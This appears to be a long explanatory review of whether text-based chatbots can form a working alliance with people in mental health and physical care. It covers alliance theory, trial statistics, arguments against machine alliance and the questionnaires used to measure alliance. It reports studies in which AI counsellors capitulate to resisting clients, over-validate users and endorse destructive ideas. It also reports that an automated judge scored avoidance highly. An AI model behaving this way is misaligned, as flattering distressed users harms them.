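# Can a disembodied AI form a working alliance with people who need care?

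## What a working alliance is and why it matters to care

A working alliance is the collaboration between a helper and the person helped. Psychotherapists also call it the therapeutic alliance. Fluckiger (2018) uses the term for the collaborative side of the relationship between therapist and client, which doesn't include everything the two may feel about each other. The idea began in psychoanalysis and has since spread to other kinds of care. It now matters for software too, because many people turn to chatbots when they are distressed, and some describe the experience much as patients describe working with a good therapist.

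Weizenbaum (1966) printed one of the earliest such conversations, still among the clearest, in *ELIZA* to show what his program of that name could do. A young woman types that her boyfriend made her come there and that he says she is depressed much of the time. The program replies that it is sorry to hear it. When she writes that she needs some help, it responds by asking what it would mean to her if she got some. She answers, "Perhaps I could learn to get along with my mother," and the program replies, "Tell me more about your family." Later she remarks that the program is like her father in some ways and that it doesn't argue with her.

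Most later research uses the account of the alliance that psychologist Edward Bordin gave in *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (1979). It has three parts: agreement on goals, an assignment of tasks, and a bond. The young woman supplied a goal when she mentioned her mother. To form an alliance, the helper would have to take up that goal, perhaps question it, and settle on it with her. The program had only a rule triggered by a word for a family member, and the conversation drifted to her father and then to bullies.

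Her task was to keep answering, but nobody told her how that would help. Bordin thought a task's success depends on how vividly the therapist can link it to the patient's own sense of what is wrong. Horvath and Marx add that both parties must see the tasks as relevant and accept responsibility for carrying them out. The remark about her father suggests that a bond was forming, at least on her side. Bordin held that every therapy needs some basic trust and that the kind of bond varies with the work. A therapist who gives a patient a form for recording each assertive act of the day creates a different kind of bond from one who shares personal feelings.

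### From psychoanalysis to any helper

Freud's patients resisted hypnosis, and when he replaced it with free association (saying whatever comes to mind), they resisted that too. According to Hatcher's *Alliance Theory and Measurement* (2010), Freud came to rely on a moderate, friendly attachment to the doctor to keep patients engaged in treatment. Richard Sterba introduced the word "alliance" in 1934 for the analyst's partnership with the reasonable, observing part of the patient. In the 1960s Ralph Greenson wrote of a "working alliance" and discussed the aims and methods of treatment openly with his patients. This annoyed classical analysts, who tended to attribute a patient's disagreement to irrational feelings carried over from earlier relationships.

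Bordin then extended the idea beyond psychoanalysis. He proposed that an alliance can form between any person who seeks change and any "change agent", such as a student and a teacher, or a community group and its leader. He also predicted that the strength of the alliance would matter more to the result than the type of therapy, though he admitted that there was little direct evidence for this in 1979. Later meta-analyses of face-to-face therapy found a link between the strength of the alliance and the result, which *The Therapeutic Alliance in Digital Mental Health Interventions for Serious Mental Illnesses* describes as modest but reliable.

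Bordin's term "change agent" doesn't specify what the agent must be, and *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* takes this as a sign that his theory might apply to smartphone apps. His wording allows that extension but is a weak reason for it, because the change agents he describes are all people. They have personalities and preferred ways of working, and they get satisfaction from the job. Bordin also thinks an alliance is strong when its demands suit both parties.

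An alliance is also easy to confuse with liking or rapport. Hatcher points out that two people can like and respect each other and get nothing done. Warmth can even obstruct the work. A patient who idealises the therapist may do well in cognitive behavioural therapy, yet struggle in a treatment that requires exploring anger at the therapist. Rapport, the ease of talk between two people, is better seen as a means of building an alliance. *When Etiquette Really Matters* (Bickmore, 2002), an early account of how a computer agent might form a working alliance, treated small talk and expressions of empathy this way, and still required the agent to make goals and tasks explicit and review them regularly.

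The psychologist Carl Rogers held that a therapist's acceptance, empathic understanding and genuineness bring about growth. In alliance theory, these qualities contribute less directly, by making it possible for patient and therapist to do the work that produces change. Hatcher considers the two views compatible but easily confused.

Satisfaction also differs from a working alliance, because it is a person's judgement of the service. A woman recovering from a broken hip may dread her exercises and grumble at the physiotherapist, but their alliance is good if they agree that the goal is for her to walk to the shop again and she does the exercises every morning. A neighbour who loves the visits and gives them top marks but never does the exercises has a weak alliance.

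### The people who need care

Many people who are in psychotherapy or waiting for it have already tried a chatbot for help. Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, questioned 812 patients at their first visit to a psychotherapy clinic at a German university hospital. Of these, 245 (30.1%) had consulted an AI chatbot about their mental health. Of the 197 users who answered a further question, 121 had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, and 82 of those 121 had found it unhelpful.

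People with physical illnesses also need alliances, because they must do much of their treatment themselves. *The importance of a good therapeutic alliance in promoting exercise motivation* applies Bordin's framework to older Norwegians in the months after a hip fracture, when the task is exercise and frailty is part of the problem.

The theory fits isolated or frail older people less well. Bordin wrote about people who seek change, and a lonely man of 88 with a failing heart may want company or comfort more than change. A helper can still agree on those goals with him, but progress is harder to see and the bond matters more. Findings from younger users may also not apply to older people. In the German clinic, 99 of the 213 patients under 30 had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, compared with 9 of the 86 who were 60 or older.

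### Scripted and generative chatbots

A scripted chatbot picks from replies that its makers wrote in advance. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this type rule-based and describes it as using decision trees, keyword matching and fixed options. ELIZA is the simplest example. It scanned a sentence for keywords, chose the highest-ranked one, and fitted the rest of the sentence into a template. It turned "I am very unhappy these days" into a question about how long the user had been very unhappy these days, and the same rule would have handled any other words after "I am". When it found no keyword, it could print a stock remark such as "Please go on" or return to something the user had typed earlier. Later scripted systems were far more elaborate and taught recognised therapeutic exercises. The best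 known is Woebot, which its maker launched in 2017 and discontinued in 2025.

*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum set out to build a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, a conversation with a machine, rather than a therapist. The therapist was one of several possible scripts. He chose it because a psychiatrist can say "Tell me about boats" without anyone concluding that the psychiatrist knows nothing about boats. The patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in saying it. Weizenbaum saw that speakers supply this assumption themselves, and that it maintains their "sense of being heard and understood".

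Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew what it was. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then turned to him and asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Berry and Ciston (2024), in *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, trace the story through his accounts of 1967 and 1976. They also found archive versions of the program's well-known published conversation, which indicate that Weizenbaum tidied it before publication. A draft from March 1965 differs in that the young woman hopes to get along with her father. The early evidence is therefore an anecdote and an edited transcript, both from the program's author. It shows that someone can want privacy with a program while knowing that it is one, but people also want privacy with a diary, so it isn't evidence of an alliance.

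In a generative chatbot, a large language model writes each reply during the conversation. The model is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words come next. ChatGPT is a general-purpose example, while researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot for therapy. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) explains that such systems respond to the user's words, the context and the developer's instructions, and cope with the long, emotional exchanges that scripted chatbots often could not handle. A generative chatbot could pick up the remark about the mother, suggest a first step, and revise the suggestion when the young woman objected. But it is harder to control, because nobody can check all its possible replies in advance, as a clinician can with a script. Some products, such as Wysa, now combine the two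 methods. Because the methods differ in these ways, a trial of a scripted chatbot is weak evidence about a generative one, even when both are called "therapy chatbots".

### The tools for reading a trial

Many trials use the same two questionnaires. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9, or PHQ-9, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, including thoughts of self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27, and the usual threshold for moderate depression is 10. A man with five symptoms on several days (1 point each) and four on more than half the days (2 each) scores 13. The GAD-7 scores seven symptoms of generalised anxiety in the same way, with a maximum of 21 and a threshold of 10 for moderate anxiety. Both scales depend on fixed wording, and Golden and Aboujaoude warn that when a chatbot paraphrases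 the questions, nobody can assume that the scores mean the same thing.

In an invented **randomised trial**, 200 people with depression, averaging 15 on the PHQ-9, are assigned by chance, 100 to a chatbot and 100 to a waiting list, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. After eight weeks, the chatbot group averages 10 and the waiting group 12. Without the **waiting-list control**, the chatbot would seem to have caused the whole 5-point fall, even though the scores of people who received nothing fell by 3. The control doesn't show what caused the remaining 2 points, which may come from the therapy or from the attention and hope that come with being offered anything at all.

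To compare that result with results on other scales, researchers divide the difference by the spread of the scores (their standard deviation). If the spread is 5 points, the **standardised mean difference** is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. A gap of 1.6 points on the GAD-7, with a spread of 4, also gives 0.4. Du and colleagues follow the convention that 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

Suppose next that the second hundred see a human therapist and end at 9, one point better than the chatbot group. Before the trial, researchers who want to argue that the chatbot is "as good" must set a **non-inferiority margin**, the largest shortfall they will accept. Say they choose 2 points. The measured shortfall of 1 is only an estimate, and with groups of this size the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.4 to 2.4 (the 95% confidence interval). That range crosses the margin, so the trial has not shown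 non-inferiority. With four times as many people and the same averages, the range would shrink to between 0.3 and 1.7. The chatbot would then pass, though it would also be measurably worse than the therapist. Whether passing would justify calling it "as good" depends on whether 2 points was a sensible margin.

A **correlation** shows how closely two measurements go together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If the hundred chatbot users rated their alliance in the second week, and those ratings correlated at 0.3 with later improvement, about 30 of the 50 people with the higher ratings would be among the 50 who improved most. Chance alone would give 25. The correlation doesn't show which caused which. Hatcher notes that patients who are already getting better tend to put more effort into the work. They may well rate the alliance higher for that reason.

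### Two separate questions

A disembodied AI is software that reaches people only through text or voice, so the first question is whether an alliance with it can exist without presence. "Presence" covers several things that a visit to a therapist provides together: a shared room, live contact, a visible face, a human at the other end, and a body that can touch and act. Any or none of these may be necessary for an alliance.

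The second question is whether the trust that such an alliance creates is deserved. Weizenbaum (1966) wrote that his program showed how easily a machine can maintain an illusion of understanding, and so perhaps of credible judgment, and warned that "a certain danger lurks there". Even if a chatbot agrees on goals with a patient, sets sensible tasks and adjusts them each week, the patient might still be wrong to count on it, because the company behind it can withdraw it, as Woebot's users learned in 2025.

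## Deciding what would count as a genuine alliance

Suppose the woman with the broken hip does her exercises with a chatbot instead of a physiotherapist. After a month, she writes on a questionnaire that she and the chatbot want the same thing and that she feels cared for. Her daughter reads the transcripts and finds that the chatbot changed nothing when her mother complained of pain. A friend remarks that nothing in the software wants her to walk again. All three can be right, because they judge whether the alliance is genuine by different criteria: how the woman experiences it, how the chatbot responds to her, and whether it wants her to recover.

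The woman describes a reported alliance. Her daughter has noticed that there is no functional alliance, and the friend has noticed that there is no mutual one. These labels are specific to this reference.

A reported alliance is the alliance as the person receiving care rates it, so an honest answer to a questionnaire or interview is enough to establish it. In a functional alliance, the two sides negotiate goals and tasks, follow them, and repair the collaboration when it breaks down, whatever either of them feels. An outsider can look for this in transcripts and in records of what the person did between conversations. In a mutual alliance, both sides share the goals, care how things turn out, and are accountable to each other. Transcripts are poor evidence of caring, but licences, contracts and complaints procedures show who is accountable to whom.

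In human care, skilful treatment, concern for the patient and the patient's approval can each occur without the others. A tired physiotherapist may adjust the exercises skilfully and forget the patient within hours, and a patient may give the highest rating to a therapist who has given up on her without saying so.

Research on chatbots has mostly looked at reported alliance. *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies of digital therapy, 16 of which dealt with goals. In several of these, users rated how far they and the chatbot agreed. In two, the chatbot set the goals at the start, and in a few others a human had settled them with the user beforehand. A user may well agree with a goal that a chatbot sets without having had any part in negotiating it.

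Software can now estimate an alliance from the transcript alone. *Can Large Language Models Support University Counseling?* describes several such systems, including CARE, which predicts how clients perceive the alliance and gives reasons for each prediction. A program that predicts the client's rating is still measuring the reported alliance, though indirectly. A functional measure would have to record what each side proposed, what the other refused, and what changed afterwards.

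### The case against a machine alliance

Several authors have argued that a chatbot cannot be a party to an alliance at all. Put together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

1. An alliance consists of agreement on goals, agreement on tasks, and a bond.
2. Only a party that can hold goals can agree on them, and a chatbot cannot hold goals.
3. The bond requires empathy. Empathy requires feeling, or at least a motive to help, and a chatbot has neither.
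4. A therapist has an identity and something at stake in the relationship. A chatbot has neither.
5. Therefore a person and a chatbot cannot form an alliance.

The claim about goals has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, holding a goal means wanting something. *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) takes this view, arguing that AI systems lack the agency and motivation to be guided towards helping anyone, so any help they give is accidental. "Accidental" seems the wrong word, because a pocket calculator reliably gets sums right without wanting to. On the weak reading, holding a goal means reliably acting towards it, which is all a functional alliance needs. A chatbot holds a goal in this sense if it reliably drops exercises that hurt the patient, keeps working towards the walk to the shop, and objects when the patient proposes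 something dangerous.

Even the weaker sense is demanding. *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of AI counsellors, defines two ways to fail when a client pushes back. A counsellor who capitulates stays warm but abandons the purpose of the session, perhaps by agreeing that change is probably unnecessary. One who confronts pursues that purpose by arguing, moralising or warning. The study reports that counsellors trained on people's preferences can become more attuned to the client but less persistent with a goal. Even if the session is pleasant, such a counsellor doesn't hold the goal in any useful sense.

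Montemayor and colleagues divide empathy into recognising what someone feels, resonating with it, and being moved to help. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* makes the same division and predicts that software will do quite well at recognition, though it shares neither joy nor sorrow. Montemayor and colleagues think empathy in a clinic depends on resonance. For example, when a patient says anxiously that her headache kept coming back, the doctor picks up the anxiety, and the patient then tells the rest of the story. The doctor does this without reasoning from a rule about patients with headaches, whereas software, in their view, can only reason from such rules.

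The three philosophers deny that their argument is about consciousness. They write that "the provider of empathy needs no qualitative states", meaning no particular inner feel. They say AI lacks a motive to help and the kind of attention that such a motive directs. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier insistence that empathy is rooted in biological experience. It also isn't obvious why no software could ever have such a motive. They respond in a footnote that even an artificial system with some claim to consciousness would lack the right social and emotional perspective, but they give little reason for thinking so. Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, object more generally that today's systems are the wrong basis for judging what artificial empathy could become. Their objection counts against the claim that AI cannot have empathy "in principle", but it doesn't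 show that chatbots already on sale have it.

The medical evidence in the paper also doesn't fully support its conclusion. Montemayor and colleagues cite studies in which patients of empathic clinicians disclosed more, followed treatment better and coped better with a cancer diagnosis. They say all these benefits depend on the patient's feeling that someone is paying attention and worrying about them. The studies therefore concern what patients perceive. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues start from perception in *In praise of empathic AI*, asking how an AI's expressions make people feel. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* adds that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Software can plausibly meet that definition, and requiring it to have feelings as well would hold it to a stricter standard.

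None of this answers the ethical half of their argument. If a patient benefits because she believes that someone is worried about her, and nobody is, the benefit depends on a false belief. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) reports a similar view, held by some, that patients in therapy or long-term treatment for chronic illness must perceive that the carer is genuinely motivated to help. A patient who knows that she is talking to software is not deceived. Montemayor and colleagues allow that she might still gain something from it, as from a "smart journal". They expect her to gain less than she would from a person, but accept that this needs testing.

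The claim about identity and stakes comes from Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They analysed ten clinical guidelines and manuals, nine of which stress the alliance, and concluded that an alliance requires human characteristics. Their best argument is that people find it easier to confide in a chatbot because no one is listening, and so they don't practise the discomfort of being in a relationship with someone. This is a grave loss for some clients. Kabrel (2025), in *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, mentions personality disorders and relational trauma, where change depends on experiencing a better relationship. It hardly matters for the woman with the broken hip. It follows that some treatments need a human being, but not that every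 alliance does.

"Stakes" covers both caring what happens and having to answer for it. A therapist can lose a licence. Kabrel points out that a chatbot cannot hold one, and that having clinicians oversee its training is not equivalent. A clinic could take responsibility for what its chatbot tells patients, which would give a patient somebody to complain to, but her claim would be against the clinic rather than the chatbot. Clients also answer to their therapists, and Kabrel thinks accountability to another person helps keep them in therapy when their motivation dips. Closing an app doesn't leave anyone waiting the way skipping an appointment does.

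*The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* argues that patients may justifiably expect mutual recognition in a clinical encounter, an idea it takes from Hegel and considers more basic than empathy. *Why care resists coding* (2026) warns that a simulation can reproduce the surface of empathy without its moral basis, which includes sensitivity to accountability. Both papers give good reasons to deny that present chatbots form mutual alliances. They rule out every kind of alliance only if an alliance is mutual by definition, and Bordin's three-part account doesn't settle whether it is.

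### Replies from ordinary therapy

Defenders of a machine alliance can also reply that human therapy doesn't meet the critics' standard. Alliance researchers have mostly relied on clients' own ratings, and they linked those ratings to results without first establishing that the therapist cared. It therefore seems arbitrary to demand proof of caring from a chatbot. That is a fair point, but those researchers could assume that the client was rating a trained and accountable person, an assumption that doesn't hold when a client gives a chatbot the same score.

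Professional warmth is also partly a performance. A therapist may not feel the interest she shows her eighth client of the day, and Montemayor and colleagues admit that people often struggle to show genuine empathy. But showing interest is a way of keeping her commitment to attend to this client on bad days as well as good ones, and she is at fault if she stops trying. A chatbot's friendly tone fulfills no such commitment unless its operator has made one.

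People care about many things they can't observe. A client would feel wronged if she discovered that her therapist had mocked her to friends after every session, even if each session had been kind and useful. This weakens the strongest argument for counting a bond with a chatbot as a genuine alliance, which is that a client observes only her therapist's words, tone and conduct, never the therapist's inner state, and a chatbot can supply the words. The client also knows that her therapist is a human being, who can be hurt and can grieve much as she can. She can't assume the same of a chatbot, and its fluent sympathy is weak evidence of feeling because it learned to write from people who had feelings.

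So the replies succeed for the reported and functional senses of alliance but don't affect the mutual one. Someone choosing a chatbot for a clinic should care most about the functional sense, because the chatbot's conduct can reveal whether it would have objected to a bad plan, which a patient's rating can't.

### The digital therapeutic nexus

Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026) use conduct as the criterion for a genuine alliance in *From Alliance to Nexus*. They think researchers extended the idea of an alliance from people to software too quickly, and they propose the term "digital therapeutic nexus". A nexus is a connection between things of different natures, and the one they propose has three levels.

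At the informational level, the system works much like a search engine. A user might ask for the early signs of a nervous breakdown or the steps of a breathing exercise. At the supportive level, a user might write that she hasn't slept well since her divorce, can't focus at work and fears that everyone wants to leave her. The system validates her feelings, asks a follow-up question and lists things that might help, but it doesn't contradict her. Cadena and colleagues consider this the most dangerous level, because a user can become attached to a system that will endorse a destructive idea as readily as a sensible one.

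At the transformational level, the system would ask about this particular divorce, her earlier relationships and the people who support her now. It would develop a plan with her for sleep and work, challenge her when clinically appropriate, watch for misunderstandings, and renegotiate when the plan went wrong. It would also have to be able to do all this without a clinician's direct oversight.

Their checklist covers both sides of the conversation:

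| Level | The system | The user |
|---|---|---|
| Informational | Gives static, impersonal answers, ignores emotional content and asks no follow-up questions | Asks for facts or instructions and discloses nothing personal |
| Supportive | Validates feelings and asks follow-up questions, but gives general guidance, avoids confrontation and does not watch for ruptures | Discloses feelings over several sessions, engages happily and never pushes back |
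| Transformational | Uses the person's history, starts or tolerates confrontation when appropriate, repairs ruptures and renegotiates goals | Discloses in depth, shows discomfort when challenged, gets past it, and bargains over goals or tasks |

An assessor goes by the dominant pattern over several conversations. A transformational system that stops to comfort someone remains transformational.

A rupture is a breakdown in the alliance, such as a disagreement, a withdrawal or a hurt, and repair is mending it. Cadena and colleagues give ruptures this much weight because they hold that agreement "requires prior challenge or disagreement rather than mere compliance or mirroring". Below the top level they rename Bordin's three parts, so that the bond becomes perceived alignment, agreement on goals becomes goal mirroring, and tasks become compliance-driven adaptation. They therefore recommend that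 researchers classify a system first and give users an alliance questionnaire only if it reaches the third level.

Agreement counts towards an alliance only if the party agreeing could have disagreed, so a "yes" from a system that says yes to everything carries no information. But a requirement for actual conflict is too strong. Suppose a woman with a broken hip says she wants to walk to the shop, and her physiotherapist agrees that this is a sensible aim. His agreement is worth having because he would have objected if she had proposed to run there next week. Actual disagreements are useful evidence that a party can object, but a checklist that requires the user's discomfort will mark down a collaboration that simply went well.

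The demand for autonomy is also hard to justify. A trainee therapist whose supervisor sits in on sessions can form an alliance, so it is unclear why a chatbot supervised by a clinician could not. Reserving questionnaires for the third level would also discard useful evidence. If users of a merely supportive chatbot rate the alliance as highly as clients of a good therapist do, researchers would learn something important about the questionnaire, but they can find this out only by giving it to those users.

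Rupture is a slightly weak criterion even for human therapy. In *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues (2026) found only four publications that measured ruptures directly and related them to results. Human therapists also cause ruptures and fail to repair them. *Emotion Talk in Psychotherapy*, a review of studies of recorded sessions, describes therapists who made a rupture worse by defending what they had said, with phrases like "yeah of course of course. but…". A chatbot shouldn't have to handle ruptures better than human therapists do to count as a partner, though one would hope for better before relying on it.

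### Whether current systems stop at the supportive level

Cadena and colleagues place all current systems at the first two levels. They rely mostly on studies from 2023 and 2024, including one in which chatbots' replies scored higher for empathy, but human therapists explored more and asked more clarifying questions. Later evidence partly supports the classification.

*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) tested 19 AI counsellors on clients who resisted and clients who did not. When clients resisted, general-purpose models shifted heavily towards explaining and gathering information, and avoided engaging with the resistance. They still got the highest marks on most measures, because the automated judge gave higher scores to fluency and avoidance. A developer who relies on such a judge could easily mistake a system that supports clients for one that helps them change.

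Members of the public have noticed the same habit. *A bridge, not a destination* (Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga, 2026) analysed 7,949 comments under ten YouTube videos about AI and mental health, and one of its five themes was that AI comforts people but validates them too much. Some users deal with this by prompting the system to be more critical. This is sensible, but the challenge then comes from the users themselves, who have to suspect their own plans before they can ask for it. Moore and colleagues point out that people with delusions or mania may have little insight of this kind, which is why a therapist must sometimes check a client's statements against reality.

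A separate question is whether a language model can repair a rupture. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 21 short conversations between a user and a chatbot, each containing at least one rupture from a clinical rating manual. They asked ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 to name the type of rupture and write the next reply. All three models chose the correct category from six broad ones every time, while 22 mental health experts did so in 73.4% of their answers. This comparison somewhat favors the models because the answer key came from the manual and may be wrong in places. For one conversation, all seven experts who read it chose minimal responding, while the key listed defensiveness.

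The experts then rated the models' repairs at 2.99 out of 5 on average. They liked the validation and found most replies a reasonable first response, but complained that the models offered solutions too quickly and assumed feelings instead of asking about them. One expert said of a chatbot that apologised only after a complaint, "the person had to tell you that it wasn't genuine". The experts didn't rate any human repairs, so 2.99 doesn't show how far the models fall short of a therapist. A single reply also can't show a repair, because a repair takes several turns and depends on how the client responds.

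*Alliance Rupture and Repair in Simulating Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Dialogues* (Chai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents ALLY, a system that supplies the missing turns of rupture and repair. ALLY pairs an AI counsellor with a simulated client whose state of alliance the counsellor can't see. After each exchange, a separate component checks the dialogue for signs of strain. If it finds a serious rupture, the counsellor stops the planned work and goes through four steps: attend to the shift, explore what felt difficult, acknowledge its own part, and renegotiate the task. The counsellor then rewrites the rest of the plan.

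One simulated client, Marcus, is a 39-year-old who likes films but fears a cinema will ask him to leave because he goes alone. The counsellor presses him for his exact thoughts and then for bodily sensations. He answers, "I don't know. It's probably nothing." The counsellor remarks that his answers have got shorter and asks how the conversation has been for him. He says he felt pushed. The counsellor admits it kept asking after he had said the fear was hard to picture, and asks what would be more comfortable. The revised plan keeps the technique but lets him sketch the fear in his own way.

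Over 228 sessions the clients had 59 major ruptures, two of which were recurrences during a repair. The counsellor detected 57 of the 59 within two turns and resolved 55 of the 57 that were not recurrences. It was weaker on minor strains, detecting 95 of 117. It rewrote 231 pending goals, but changed the technique in only seven sessions and completed the plan in 223. It neither gave in nor pressed on regardless, which is how something that holds a goal in the weaker sense would behave.

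These figures need a large qualification because the same team wrote the rules for how the simulated clients take offence and how they get over it. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that these clients show strain more clearly than real ones, and they warn against applying the detection rates to real counselling. Twenty licensed therapists who read samples gave the ruptures, repairs and new plans average ratings between 3.52 and 3.72 out of 5, which is no more than respectable. Each simulation also lasts only one session, so ALLY can't draw on a long history, which the third level of the nexus checklist requires.

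Cadena and colleagues are therefore about right on how general-purpose chatbots behave by default, but too sweeping on what current models can do. With a component that detects strain and a procedure for repair, a language model can do much of what the third level requires, at least with simulated clients. It is still unknown whether it can do so with frightened or angry people. *Psychological Therapy in the Age of Large Language Models* notes that real clients often signal a rupture by becoming more polite and compliant, which is easy to mistake for progress. It also cites evidence that language models do not safely manage ruptures involving suicide or psychosis. *The Digital Mirror* questions whether a well-judged challenge would feel authentic from a system with no life or point of view of its own. Trials of how users react could settle that question.

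### A test for each sense

| Sense | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | The person says that they share goals with the chatbot, that the tasks make sense and that they trust it | The person rates it low on these points, or likes it but sees no shared goal |
| Functional | The chatbot objects to a harmful goal without prompting, changes a task after a complaint, keeps the purpose, and sticks to the change later | It drops the purpose when the person pushes back, presses on unchanged, or apologises and then repeats the mistake |
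| Mutual | Each side answers to the other for its part, and there is reason beyond the chatbot's own words to think that it cares about the outcome | No party to the relationship answers for the outcome, or the only sign of caring is that the chatbot says so |

Nobody yet has an accepted way to show that software cares, so an assessor can rule out a mutual alliance more easily than confirm one. A clinic can run the functional test before any patient uses the system. A tester plays the woman with the broken hip and says she will do triple the exercises so she can dance at a wedding on Saturday. A few days later she says that the exercises hurt and she won't do them. Later still she answers everything with "fine". The tester looks at how the chatbot replies each time and which exercises it suggests the following week.

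## Measuring the alliance that people report

Researchers who want to know whether people form an alliance with a chatbot usually take a questionnaire written for therapy clients and replace "therapist" with the chatbot's name. They most often use the Working Alliance Inventory, Short Revised (WAI-SR). It has 12 items, four each on tasks, goals and the bond, and clients rate each one from 1 ("seldom") to 5 ("always"). The score is the average of these ratings and measures only the alliance that people report.

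### Changing one word

In one of the task items, the client reports whether the work gives her new ways of looking at her problem. This item still works fairly well after the change of name, because software, like a book, can help people see a problem differently. But a therapist chose the exercise for this client and could have chosen another, whereas a scripted chatbot may offer everyone the same one.

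A goal item is about whether the client and therapist set goals together. In a clinic, a high rating suggests that one of them proposed a goal and the other had a say in it, but in an app it may mean that the user picked "sleep better" from a menu.

The bond items are the hardest to interpret when people rate a chatbot. In one of them, clients rate whether they believe that the therapist likes them. Therapists like some clients more than others, so a client who gives a 5 has noticed signs that her therapist likes her, or thinks she has. A scripted chatbot has the same friendly lines for everyone. A user who gives it a 5 may believe that it likes her or may only mean that the lines are friendly, and her score doesn't show which.

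*Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent* (Darcy, Daniels and colleagues, 2021) gives the average score for each item among users of Woebot. *Evaluating the Therapeutic Alliance With a Free-Text CBT Conversational Agent (Wysa)* (Beatty, Malik and colleagues, 2022) does the same for Wysa, which delivers cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). In both studies, the item with the highest average was that the user and the chatbot respect each other (4.20 for Woebot, 4.40 for Wysa), and the item with the lowest was that the sessions had made the user clearer about how she might change (2.53 and 2.92).

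The item on respect combines two questions, one about the user's attitude and one about the chatbot's. In *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory*, Ashur, Saar and colleagues (2025) use a version of it as their example of awkward rewording and warn that such items may lead people to treat a program as a person. After five days of typing to a polite program, a user probably gives a high mark because nothing disrespectful has happened.

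Two of the goal items show a gap that the average hides and that a designer can do something about. Woebot's users gave 3.54 to working towards goals that both sides had agreed, but only 2.88 to having set goals together with it. For Wysa the figures were 3.77 and 3.38. So people felt that they shared a goal with the chatbot more often than they felt they had helped to choose it.

Both chatbots also asked the questions themselves, in the chat, and thanked the user afterwards. A therapist who asked a client face to face "Do you believe I like you?" would expect a kind answer. People may be less polite to software, but a plain form on a separate screen would avoid the problem.

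### Choosing among five questionnaires

Other questionnaires are designed to fit the software better. The Working Alliance Inventory for Internet Interventions (WAI-I) also has 12 items, which its developers adapted from the WAI-SR for programmes with a human helper. Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026), in *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, gave it to users of CanRelax, an app that teaches relaxation to people with cancer and has no human helper. They put the app's name in the task and goal items, and the name of its scripted chatbot, Lumy, in the bond items. This is sensible because the exercises come from the app and the encouragement comes from Lumy, but it means that the overall score averages people's opinions of the app and of Lumy.

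The digital version (D-WAI) cuts the inventory to six items, two for each subscale. It is short enough to repeat often, but if people misunderstand one item, half of that subscale is affected. *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-point scale on which a low number means a strong alliance. On the other questionnaires here, a high number means a strong alliance, so comparing scores across studies requires checking the direction of each scale first.

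The mobile Agnew Relationship Measure (mARM) is for apps that people use without a guide. Users rate 25 statements from 1 to 7 on the bond, partnership, confidence in the treatment, openness, and their own initiative. The mARM is good for finding out whether people hold things back from the chatbot, which the WAI-SR doesn't measure. But it has no separate scores for goals and tasks, so researchers can't tell from a low score whether the user dislikes the aim or only the exercises.

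Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2025), in *Exploring user characteristics, motives, and expectations and the therapeutic alliance*, waited four weeks before giving the mARM to users of Clare, a mental health chatbot that people can phone or text. They had found no study that gave the mARM sooner, and judged from its wording that the relationship needed time to develop. They gave the WAI-SR after three to five days because earlier chatbot studies had done so. Their reasoning about the mARM seems to apply equally to the WAI-SR, which asks about agreed goals and being liked despite disapproval.

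Ashur and colleagues developed the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory (ETAI). It keeps Bordin's three parts in one section and adds three subjects: whether users feel connected to a character or to the people behind the program, whether the program makes them feel accountable, and how emotionally invested they are. "Accountable" here means that users feel they ought to keep going, not that anyone is accountable to them.

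| Questionnaire | What it asks about | What it leaves out | When to give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAI-SR, renamed | Tasks, goals and bond, four items each | Anything specific to software | After a few weeks and again near the end; an early rating is mostly a first impression |
| WAI-I | The same three parts, reworded for internet programmes | A single thing to rate, if app and chatbot have different names | Week 4 in the CanRelax study |
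| D-WAI | The same three parts, two items each | Half the items, and with them much of the detail | Repeatedly, where a longer form would annoy people |
| mARM | Bond, partnership, confidence, openness, initiative | Separate scores for goals and tasks | From week 4, on Schäfer and colleagues' judgement |
| ETAI | Bordin's parts, plus relatedness, accountability and emotional investment | Comparison with most published scores | Once people have worked through a good part of the programme |

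A clinic that wants to compare its chatbot with published results has little choice but to use the WAI-SR, since most published figures come from it. The ETAI looks better for a program with no named character, where it would be absurd to ask users to rate "the program likes me".

### What the total hides

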